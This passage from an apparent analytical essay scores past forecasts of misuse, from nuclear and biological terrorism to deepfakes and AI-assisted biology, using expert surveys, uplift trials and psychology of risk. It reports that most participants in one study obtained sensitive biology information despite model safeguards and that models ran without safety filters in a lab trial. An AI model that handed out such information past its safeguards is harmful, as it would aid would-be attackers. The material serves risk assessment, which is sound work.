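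The Cato Institute's main complaint was that in over 100 pages the commission never showed how it had reached its figure, except by saying that it had talked to many experts. One commissioner, the political scientist Graham Allison, had made similar forecasts before. In 1995 he saw "every reason to anticipate" nuclear terrorism against American targets before the end of the decade without a determined programme of action. In 2004 he called a nuclear terrorist attack on America more likely than not within ten years. He repeated that judgment in 2006 with the same ten-year period, which moved the deadline from 2014 to 2016.

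### What 85 experts told Senator Lugar

Three years before the commission reported, Senator Lugar, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, asked experts to estimate risks as percentages. For *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005), he sent questions to 132 specialists in weapons and national security and got 85 replies. He asked them for the chance of a major biological terrorist attack "that inflicts numerous fatalities". That is a better test of whether a forecast came true than the commission's, although he did not define "numerous".

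*Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) reported that none of the attacks in the survey had occurred. The Brier scores below assume this is correct.

| Attack within ten years | Median | Average | Brier score of the median | Brier score of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 20% | 29.2% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Major biological attack | 20% | 32.6% | 0.04 | 0.11 |
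| Major chemical attack | 15% | 30.5% | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Dirty bomb affecting much of a city | 40% | 40% | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The verdict on chemical weapons is somewhat debatable. In 2007, insurgents in Iraq set off truck bombs loaded with chlorine. Some of these attacks killed many people, but most of the deaths came from the blast rather than the gas.

The median expert did quite well on three of the four questions. The averages are higher because some people gave very high answers, and at least one put the chance of a major biological attack at 100%, which scores 1. Booker and colleagues also found an unusual number of answers between 50% and 59%, perhaps because people say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea. The median chemical forecast was 15% for both five and ten years, which would mean the second five years carried no risk.

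The figure most likely to make headlines was Lugar's own suggestion that the combined risk of some kind of WMD attack was as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten. If the four risks were independent, the ten-year medians would combine to 67% and the averages to 80%. Lugar pointed out that they are not independent, and his 70% was a judgment rather than a calculation. It scores 0.49. He had also warned that the survey was not a scientific poll, but most of the documents that Booker and colleagues found citing it took the numbers at face value.

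### The wager between Martin Rees and Steven Pinker

In 2017 the astronomer Martin Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker $400 that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause at least a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. Pinker thought such an extreme and unprecedented event was unlikely, and that very few people want senseless destruction. Ostertag quotes the terms of the bet, which define a "bioerror" as an accident with the same effect as a terrorist attack. Casualties should ideally include people who need hospital treatment, and the bet would use the highest count from any official health body.

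COVID-19 then easily met the bet's condition on casualties. Rees wins if the virus escaped from a laboratory and loses if it passed naturally from animals to people. The terms named three bodies that could count the casualties but none to rule on the cause, and they didn't specify a winner if the cause remained uncertain. Rees (2021), in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, still treated the outcome as open six months after the deadline. UnHerd also described the bet as expired but not settled. Ridley expected Rees to pay at the end of the year and thought this would probably be the wrong result.

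The origin of the virus is still in dispute. Some American intelligence agencies favor a natural origin and others a laboratory accident, mostly with low confidence, so the fairest verdict on Rees's forecast is "open". Even a win for Rees would not confirm a forecast of bioterrorism, because a laboratory accident is not misuse and nobody has shown that anyone released the virus on purpose. A threat model needs separate probabilities for accidents and deliberate attacks, because different precautions prevent them.

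### Why so few attacks came

In *Assessing the Threat of Bioterrorism*, the arms control scholar Leitenberg argued that officials had confused vulnerability with threat. Studies of what an attack could do to a city assumed that someone was able and willing to carry it out, and then calculated the deaths. To judge the threat, analysts needed evidence about actual groups, and there was very little such evidence. Leitenberg found only four significant attempts by non-state actors.

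| Attempt | What happened |
|---|---|
| Rajneesh cult, Oregon, 1984 | Made 751 people ill with food poisoning in a failed attempt to influence a local election; nobody died |
| Aum Shinrikyo, Japan, 1990–93 | Tried to grow two dangerous bacteria but never obtained a harmful strain of either |
| Al Qaeda, Afghanistan, 1997–2001 | Never obtained a harmful strain, and had barely started work when soldiers seized the site |
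| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | Made 22 people ill, of whom five died |

Aum is the best evidence for the practical difficulty. It had money and scientists and wanted to kill large numbers of people, but its biological work still failed early. Its chemical attacks killed people, but far fewer than they might have. Al Qaeda had the motive too, but its biological work also failed early, and Leitenberg calls it extremely incompetent. He saw no public sign that any other international terrorist group had begun such a project since, and he regarded most jihadist talk of biological weapons as rhetoric.

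The commissioners and Leitenberg drew opposite lessons from the anthrax letters. The FBI blamed Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who died in 2008 before any trial. In their 2011 editorial, the commission's leaders argued that, if the FBI was right, one person with no experience of making weapons and no unusual equipment had produced a high-quality weapon, and could have made much more in a few months. Leitenberg pointed out that the same man had worked with anthrax for 20 years in a government laboratory, with access to dangerous strains and excellent working conditions. Both descriptions are accurate, and the case shows that a trained insider can make such a weapon, but it is very weak evidence about what a terrorist group without one could do. A panel of the US National Academies also concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

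The commission had accepted part of the critics' case. Leitenberg quotes its report as agreeing with intelligence estimates that terrorists' biological abilities were "rudimentary". That is hard to reconcile with odds above 50% in five years, unless the commission expected those abilities to improve quickly or chemical and radiological weapons to account for most of the risk. Senator William Frist went further in 2005, calling a biological attack "inevitable" within the next ten years. Taken literally, that is a forecast of 100%, which scores 1 unless the ricin letters count as an attack.

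The years without the predicted attack count more against the commissioners' probability estimate than against their argument that the danger was real, because even a 10% chance of an attack that kills tens of thousands of people would justify a good deal of spending. Leitenberg's reply was partly about cost. By his figures, the government had appropriated $64 billion for biological defence since 2001, while infections caught in American hospitals killed an estimated 99,000 people a year.

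He also argued that the warnings could create the threat. In 1999 al Qaeda's second-in-command, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote to a deputy that the group had noticed biological weapons only because "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly worrying about how easy they were to make. A warning like this can make the misuse it predicts more likely, the reverse of a self-defeating forecast. One letter doesn't show how often this happens, and al Qaeda's project failed, but the letter is a reason to be careful about how much detail public warnings give.

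### A test that a model passed five years early

If a lack of skill has held attackers back, as Leitenberg argued, then language models that supply skill could make the past record a poor guide. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* examined this possibility by surveying 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Both groups estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028.

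The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about experiments that have gone wrong. The two figures are consistent only if the experts saw at most about a one-in-five chance of a model doing this soon, because 0.2 × 1.5% is already 0.3%. The median respondent did not expect it until after 2030, according to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. But when the institute and the non-profit SecureBio had virologists take the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached that level by April 2025.

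So the forecasters' dates for the test were at least five years too late. The forecast of 1.5% can't be scored until 2028 is over, and even then one year without an epidemic would fit 0.3% and 1.5% almost equally well. The respondents also thought that precautions would lower the risk. The median expert put it at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus, but at 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing safeguards and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

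A later survey suggests that the jump to 1.5% was too large. When the same institute asked 77 people about 2028, after models had passed the test, the median was again 0.3%. The later group was a different mix of people, and its question also covered any outbreak that did $1 trillion of damage, which should have raised the answer. The most likely explanation is that models passing the test alarmed people less after it happened than when it was hypothetical, because they had seen how little else changed.

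### The laboratory trial

The second survey accompanied the largest experiment so far on whether AI helps beginners do real laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with no teacher and no written instructions. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks that together stood in for producing a virus. The virus was harmless, and the models ran without their usual biological safety filters.

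Four people with language models succeeded (5.2%), as did five people without them (6.6%). The trial showed no clear benefit from AI, but so few people succeeded that two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With the rates they got, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

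Other results from the trial favour AI slightly. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. It also got further through the work, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped a little in 2025, and a fivefold effect on tasks like these is very unlikely.

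Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because videos show how to do the physical steps. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. The heaviest users of the models did no better on the one task for which the researchers could check this. The AI group also became less confident that AI was helping between the second week and the eighth.

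### Who forecast the trial best

The institute had collected forecasts of the trial before anyone knew the results. This is one of the few cases in the field where different kinds of expert forecast the same outcome and the result was then clear. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reported the median forecasts.

| Group | Success with internet only | Success with language models | Ratio |
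|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The median forecasts of the 30 biosecurity experts fell between those of the other two groups. All three groups expected AI to help more than it did. Because there were so few successes, the true success rates are uncertain and could be roughly 3% to 14% for the internet group and 2% to 13% for the AI group. The overall forecast of 12% without AI was therefore reasonable, but the forecast of 27% with AI was clearly too high, and even the superforecasters' 16% was somewhat high.

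The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, although they did not predict the largest effect from AI. They expected it to raise success by only a third (last column). Their larger mistake was to think that 30% of beginners could do the work using only the internet, perhaps because experienced people forget how hard it was to learn. A risk assessment that relied on them would have overestimated both the existing danger and the danger from AI, but underestimated the danger from AI relative to the existing one.

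The ranking of the groups is uncertain. Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between them, although the order stayed the same in more than 75% of resamples of the data. The forecasts also covered only one trial, which amounts to a single question with two parts, so they can't establish that generalists forecast better than specialists.

After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also expected slow progress, forecasting that 7% of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Forecasters had greatly underestimated the pace of progress on the virology test, and these forecasts could also prove too low.

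### Large effects on a computer

Other studies have found large effects from the same generation of models. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Beginners with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (range 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

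The study had 57 participants, fewer than the laboratory trial, and a few of them found some of the questions online. Participants also knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. But an effect that large seems unlikely to be due to chance. The models often scored higher alone than beginners did using them, so the beginners weren't getting all the help the models could give.

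Studies of planning show the same change over time. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two controlled studies from 2024 that found no significant effect, and a 2025 trial by Anthropic in which people with its Claude Opus 4 model scored 2.53 times as high as those without. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that leading AI agents now match or exceed human experts on multi-step computer work without human help. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

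Two explanations for the gap lead to different forecasts. The first is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and a chatbot can't easily pass on. If so, better models will help only slowly. The second is that the models of 2025 gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) checked this for one of the core tasks, using the trial's chat logs and notebooks. The original analysis had credited 56 people in the AI group with making the right choices on paper before starting the hands-on part. The reanalysis found that only 29 had used an approach that could work. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41% rather than 21%.

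Models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes, so a new trial could well find a larger effect. The 41% is an upper estimate, though, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better with their hands. Rodriguez and colleagues are from SecureBio. A week earlier, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), also by SecureBio scientists, had argued that inexperience is a weak defence. The trial gives that view some support, since more than half of the internet-only group grew cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher.

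Judgment is another obstacle, even for current models. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to a point where the scientists had to choose their next experiment. The two best agents met about 41% of the criteria for a good choice. They interpreted past results well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed but hadn't applied it. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that older tests use clean images from scientific papers, whereas daily laboratory work involves many failed experiments and ambiguous images.

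No newer laboratory trial of the same kind has settled the question. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described such a trial as yet to be done.

### Test scores, laboratory success and attacks

A written exam on locks, a lock on a workbench and a bicycle outside the station measure three different things. Someone could score 95% on the exam, open one lock in 20 at the bench, and never steal a bicycle. For biological weapons, the corresponding quantities are a model's score on a test, the share of people who succeed in a laboratory with its help, and the number of attacks. A rough formula for the last is

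attacks per year = people who want to attack × share who try each year × chance that an attempt succeeds

None of the factors is a test score. AI matters through the third factor, the chance of success, and perhaps through the second, if it persuades more people that they could succeed. The chance of success is the product of the chances of getting past many steps, and AI can raise it only at steps where people would otherwise fail. If 80% of beginners already get past a step with the help of YouTube, a perfect assistant can raise the success rate at that step by a factor of 1.25 at most. At a step that 10% get past, it could in principle raise the rate tenfold. That is how the same models could make people four times as accurate on hard questions and have little effect in a laboratory.

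The trial also left out steps that mattered in the past. Hong and colleagues supplied the materials and equipment, and their participants never had to combine the tasks into one project or hide from the police. Aum and al Qaeda both failed to obtain a harmful strain. In these respects, the beginners' success rate in the trial overstates a terrorist's chance of success. It may understate that chance in other respects, because a determined group could take longer than eight weeks, use better models and learn to use them well. One of the trial's researchers, writing for the evaluation group METR (2026), says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real-world effect.

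Forecasters have had trouble converting evidence of what AI can do into estimates of epidemic risk. In the first survey, the experts multiplied the risk of an epidemic by five if a model matched virologists on a test. In the second, respondents who imagined a trial in which AI raised laboratory success from 5% to 25% multiplied the risk by only a little more than two, from 0.3% to 0.7%. The groups differed, but a fivefold increase in beginners' success in a laboratory should be much stronger evidence of danger than a test result. The second group's answer is more sensible because it allows for the other steps between laboratory success and an attack.

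Beginners may also be the wrong people to study. The only lethal case on Leitenberg's list apparently involved a trained scientist, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training may gain more from AI than novices, because they ask better questions and can recognise a wrong answer. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have helped weapons development. None counts as realized harm, but they suggest that some of the people of concern already have laboratory skills. The METR article calls for trials with experts, which it warns will be harder to run because expert teams are difficult to recruit and success is harder to define when the work is new.

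## The errors that recur, and what causes them

Sorting the verdicts by technology and by part of the threat model shows where forecasters tend to go wrong. Each cell covers several forecasts, so it is a judgment about how most of them turned out.

| Technology | Actor | Means | Target | Scale | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes in elections | Partly right | Mostly wrong (ordinary lies did more) | Right | Too high | Seldom stated |
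| Cloned voices and faces in fraud | Right | Right | Right | About right | Not stated |
| Fake sexual images | Partly right (missed schoolchildren) | Right | Right | Too low | Not stated |
| Cyberattacks | Partly right (missed ransomware gangs) | Right | Right | Too high | Too early |
| Drones | Partly right (armies used far more) | Right | Partly right | Too high for terrorists | Right for single drones, too early for swarms |
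| Biological weapons | No matching attack | No matching attack | Seldom stated | Too high | Too early |

Forecasters correctly predicted how people would misuse a technology in four of the five rows that events can test, probably because anyone can try out a tool before criminals adopt it. They were worse at predicting who would misuse it, and they got the scale wrong in five rows out of six. They seldom gave dates, and most of the dates they gave were too early.

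The table has only six rows, and they overlap because Chesney and Citron wrote about two of the subjects and Brundage and colleagues wrote about several. Forecasts got the scale wrong in five rows and overestimated it in four of those. If overestimates and underestimates were equally likely, at least four of five errors would be overestimates 19% of the time. These are also the best-known forecasts, and frightening forecasts are probably more likely to become well known, so forecasts in general may be less alarmist than the ones in the table.

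### Six suspected errors

The table shows that forecasters gave too much weight to single dramatic attacks in elections, on computer networks and with biological weapons, as critics often say. But forecasters were right to worry about hostile states, which critics also say they overrated. States were behind the first documented AI hacking campaign and much of the intrusion into infrastructure.

There is better support for the charge that forecasters infer intent from capability. It fits the biological row, where Leitenberg made the same complaint, and the election row. *Generative Propaganda* criticises a line of security research that predicts misuse from what AI tools can do, because social factors affect whether people use those capabilities at all. It also disagrees with sceptics who explain the shortage of political deepfakes only by quality, cost or distribution, since the creators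 it interviewed worried about lawsuits and their reputations. Yet capability was a good guide to fake sexual images, because many people already wanted to make them and ran little risk. Leaving motive and risk out of the estimate distorts a forecast most when few people have the motive.

The main error in the election row was probably ignoring cheaper substitutes. Propagandists had little use for deepfakes when a misleading caption would do. Bateman, who compared each scenario with the crime it would replace, made the most accurate fraud forecasts. That is only one author's record, but the comparison also works for hacking, where AI was the cheaper substitute for skilled staff.

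Only one row directly supports the claim that forecasters neglect private victims, though it is also the only row where they underestimated the harm. They described the victims correctly but gave them little weight. The University College London delegates, for example, put stalking near the bottom of their list. Fraud also has private victims, and the forecasts in that row were good. The count of research papers is stronger evidence of neglect, but it measures what people did about the forecasts.

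Forecasters often misjudge timing. Harm has mostly come later than they expected, while AI capabilities have often come sooner, as with the virology test that a model passed at least five years earlier than forecast. The two errors can cancel out. A forecaster who expects both a capability and the resulting harm in 2030 will look accurate if the capability arrives in 2025 and criminals take five years to adopt it.

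The last suspected error is treating a vivid chain of events as likely. The table can't test this because most of the scenarios came without probabilities, so the evidence comes from experiments.

### Why a detailed story seems likely

In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. Both groups answered on a nine-point scale from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

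The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. (Both are geometric means, which give less weight to a few very high answers.) This can't be right, because every world with an invasion and a suspension is also a world with a suspension:

P(invasion and suspension) ≤ P(suspension)

Yet the professional forecasters rated the longer story more than three times as likely, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. The effect was smaller in a second pair of questions, where they put the chance of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and the chance of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%.

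Tversky and Kahneman thought that people judging a scenario start from the wrong probability. If Soviet troops had invaded Poland, a diplomatic break would have been quite likely, perhaps 20%. That figure comes to mind easily, and people adjust it too little for the small chance of an invasion. If that chance was 1%, the probability of an invasion followed by a diplomatic break was 0.2%.

Adding a motive also makes an event seem more probable, and threat models nearly always include one. In another experiment, students ranked the possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman, with 1 as the most probable. Students who read that he had killed an employee gave that finding an average rank of 3.17. The average was 2.90 among students who read that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police", even though he could have had other reasons.

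The Istanbul experiment doesn't show which estimate was wrong. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves. The people who read about Poland may have thought of a real route to a crisis that the others had overlooked, in which case 0.14% was too low. Neither event happened in 1983, but both estimates were so small that the outcome of a single year doesn't help in choosing between them.

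Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that something is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way to estimate probability. One of their reasons applies directly to attack plans, which succeed through a single series of likely steps but can fail in dozens of ways that are each unlikely. If an attack needs ten steps and each has a 90% chance of working, it fails 65% of the time, but scenarios rarely describe these individual failures.

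Fewer people make the error when they have to think about the parts. In a question about a health survey, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. That share fell to 31% when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55, to 25% when the question asked for numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11% with both changes.

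### How much the news distorts judgment

Psychologists have also long blamed the news for people's misjudgments of risk. People who use the availability heuristic judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, so heavily reported dangers should seem more common than they are. In the classic study, *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked people to estimate how many Americans died each year from 41 causes. The researchers concluded that people overestimated deaths from dramatic causes, such as homicide and tornadoes, and underestimated deaths from quiet ones, such as diabetes. The newspaper they examined reported homicide 9.6 times as often as suicide, although suicide killed more people.

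The evidence for this bias, which would explain the attention to political deepfakes, is weaker than its fame suggests. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed the original data together with later data from Germany and Switzerland. The media over-reported dramatic causes of death in all three countries. People reliably overestimated those causes only in the original study, and the combined data favoured the view that they have no such bias. Further analysis suggested that people judge these risks more by deaths among those they know than by deaths in the news.

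It is unclear how far Pachur's result applies to AI misuse. Most people know somebody with heart disease, but in 2018 hardly anyone knew a victim of a deepfake, so forecasters had little to go on except the news. The three datasets also cover only 204 people, who estimated current death rates rather than ranking future threats.

Lichtenstein and colleagues also found that people tended to overestimate small frequencies and underestimate large ones. Forecasters who did the same would give too much weight to rare disasters and too little to everyday abuse, even if they had seen no dramatic news coverage.

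### Benchmarks, data and headlines

News coverage can also distort a whole field by influencing where money and careers go, even if it doesn't distort anyone's judgment. Raza gives this as one of three reasons why deepfake detection research stayed focused on videos of public figures.

One reason is that researchers inherit benchmarks, the standard datasets they use to compare detectors. A graduate student who tests a detector on a well-known set of face videos can compare its score with those of other detectors. A student who collects scam calls instead has to persuade reviewers that the test itself makes sense, though both students may know which problem hurts more people.

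Another reason is that researchers can't share data on some of the worst harms. They can freely download videos of faces, but they can't share intimate images of real victims or collect child abuse images at all. Phone companies and the police hold recordings of scam calls. Finally, heavy news coverage of striking cases influences researchers as well as the public, because funders, workshops and special issues take up the same subjects.

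Raza doesn't test these explanations directly, for example by interviewing researchers or comparing grants, but the count of papers allows a rough check. More than a quarter of the papers concern synthetic voices, which make fewer headlines than political videos. Almost all of these follow the style of ASVspoof, an established series of voice benchmarks, so inherited benchmarks explain the pattern better than headlines do. The lack of data is a convincing explanation for sexual imagery but a weaker one for phone scams, since researchers could pay actors to make the calls.

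All three reasons explain why a field keeps working on a threat, but not why it chose that threat in the first place. The choice looks partly accidental. The Reddit user who gave deepfakes their name in late 2017 mostly put celebrities' faces into pornography. According to Raza, computer scientists took up the problem of detecting swapped faces, while Chesney and Citron gave policymakers examples about public figures. Each group's work then made the other's seem more important.

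### Duties and incentives on both sides

Security agencies have a good reason to dwell on the worst case, because missing an attack usually costs far more than a false alarm. If a missed attack costs M and a false alarm costs F, an agency should warn whenever the probability of an attack is above

F / (F + M)

If M is 19 times F, the agency should warn whenever the probability of an attack is above 5%. At exactly 5%, 19 in 20 warnings would be false alarms, but all of them would have been sensible. A long list of predicted attacks that never happened is therefore weak evidence of bad judgment. The mistake is to describe such a risk as "more likely than not" when it is only likely enough to justify preparing for it.

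Officials also have a strong reason to overestimate threats, because they remember who was blamed for missing one. The commission that investigated the attacks of September 2001 said the most important failure was one of imagination. But exaggerating can hurt officials too, as American intelligence agencies learned when Iraq turned out not to have the weapons they had described. And people whose job is to consider the worst case don't have to inflate their forecasts. The NCSC, a security agency, made sober forecasts about AI that were in one respect too low.

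Companies that sell protection, researchers who need grants and journalists who need readers can all gain from an alarming forecast. The clearest recorded effect is that the press changed Barrett's "likely" to "will". It is harder to show that the forecasts themselves were less accurate because of financial interests. Deeptrace, which sold deepfake detection, correctly predicted that undressing software would spread. A forecaster's financial interest is a good reason to check how they counted, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong.

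Sceptics have incentives too, and a short record makes them look better than they are. If a disaster has a 5% chance of happening each year, someone who says every January that it won't happen that year has a 60% chance of being right ten times in a row (0.95¹⁰) and earning a reputation for good sense. When the disaster does happen, other people suffer most of the damage. Hwang's two bets had the advantage of a short record, since each covered a brief period that would probably pass without a dramatic event.

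AI developers and social networks also benefit if people think misuse is rare, because safeguards cost money and delay products. But a company that calls its model dangerous also advertises its capability. Writers can build careers on debunking threats as well as on warning of them, and anyone who has publicly dismissed a threat has a reason to interpret new cases narrowly. Kapoor and Narayanan, for instance, were checking their own prediction when they reviewed the 2024 deepfakes, though they published their reasoning for each case, so readers can dispute it.

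### Underestimating AI progress

Forecasters who overestimated harm have often underestimated what the technology would be able to do. The best evidence comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

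| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% gets a Brier score of (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1, and the experts' 8.6% gets 0.84. The same improvement in language models lies behind all four results, so they should count as one large surprise rather than four. But the forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, and it cost $7.50.

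Machine-learning researchers seem to learn from such surprises faster than generalist forecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which the researcher Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores from machine-learning researchers and superforecasters from 2021 to 2023. Both groups' initial forecasts were far too low. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters were still underestimating progress.

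Most forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in October. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

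Todd had expected faster progress than most and was still far off on some questions. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September. Todd blames two mistakes. When progress sped up in 2024, it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also thought of gains in percentage points rather than ratios. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the equivalent rise from 10% is to 20%, not 12%.

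Todd has argued since early 2025 that AI might match people across the board by 2030, so the conclusion fits a view he already held. Other scorings are less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was almost exactly right, at 40% against an actual 40.7%. The clear miss was on Cybench, a hacking test and the one in the set most directly relevant to misuse, where the forecast was 20 points too low.

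At least one detailed forecast overestimated the speed of AI progress. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI progress speeds up until machines far surpass people. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's co-writers, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later raised to about 75%. That pace is still fast, because *AI 2027* was one of the most aggressive scenarios anyone took seriously.

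Forecasters were much better at predicting AI's effects on the wider world. Todd points out that most of them, Todd included, rightly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. So their errors seem to be more about what models can do than about how quickly society changes in response. A misuse forecast needs a separate estimate for each.

### Who forecasts better

On the 38 tournament questions with known answers, experts in the relevant field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be chance. The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but less accurate on the price of hydrogen. Both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

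The Forecasting Research Institute reports that individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

Misuse forecasts also include many rare events, for which the no-change rule would look very accurate until the first attack. It would have done well on decisive election deepfakes and mass-casualty bioterrorism, and very badly on fake sexual images. The trend rule would have done better on those images, since Deeptrace's count of deepfake videos rose 84% in seven months, a rate that would nearly triple the count each year. But neither rule could have predicted the first AI-run break-in, because there was no earlier case to extend.

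The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule. A median removes errors that people make separately, such as one person's wild guess, but keeps errors they share. When almost everybody gives the olympiad result a low probability, the median is low too.

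AI systems may soon belong in the comparison. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. In 2026, four of the professionals still beat every individual AI forecaster.

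Accuracy on short-run questions has not helped to settle the disagreement about long-run risks. In the tournament data, the correlations between people's accuracy so far and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of argument, with rewards for sharing their best points, barely changed either side's views. The next set of tournament questions resolves in 2030.

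## Correcting an AI threat model step by step

Someone writing a threat model can guard against the recurring errors by working through seven steps before settling on a probability.

| Step | Error it guards against |
|---|---|
| 1. Name the actor and what they gain | Inferring intent from capability |
| 2. List cheaper ways to the same end | Ignoring substitutes |
| 3. Start from a base rate | Giving too much weight to a dramatic case |
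| 4. Break the path into conditional steps | Finding a detailed story likely |
| 5. Forecast capability, adoption and harm separately | Misjudging the timing |
| 6. Search for ordinary harms to private people | Giving too little weight to everyday abuse |
| 7. Register dated forecasts and a review date | Never finding out which estimates were wrong |

The writer should describe the actor specifically enough to suggest what would stop them. "Malicious actors" is too vague, but "a 15-year-old who wants to amuse his friends" suggests that a teacher's warning might work. The writer should also note what the actor gains and risks. If no one obviously gains, the writer should lower the estimate, unless the actor is a government whose motives could change within days.

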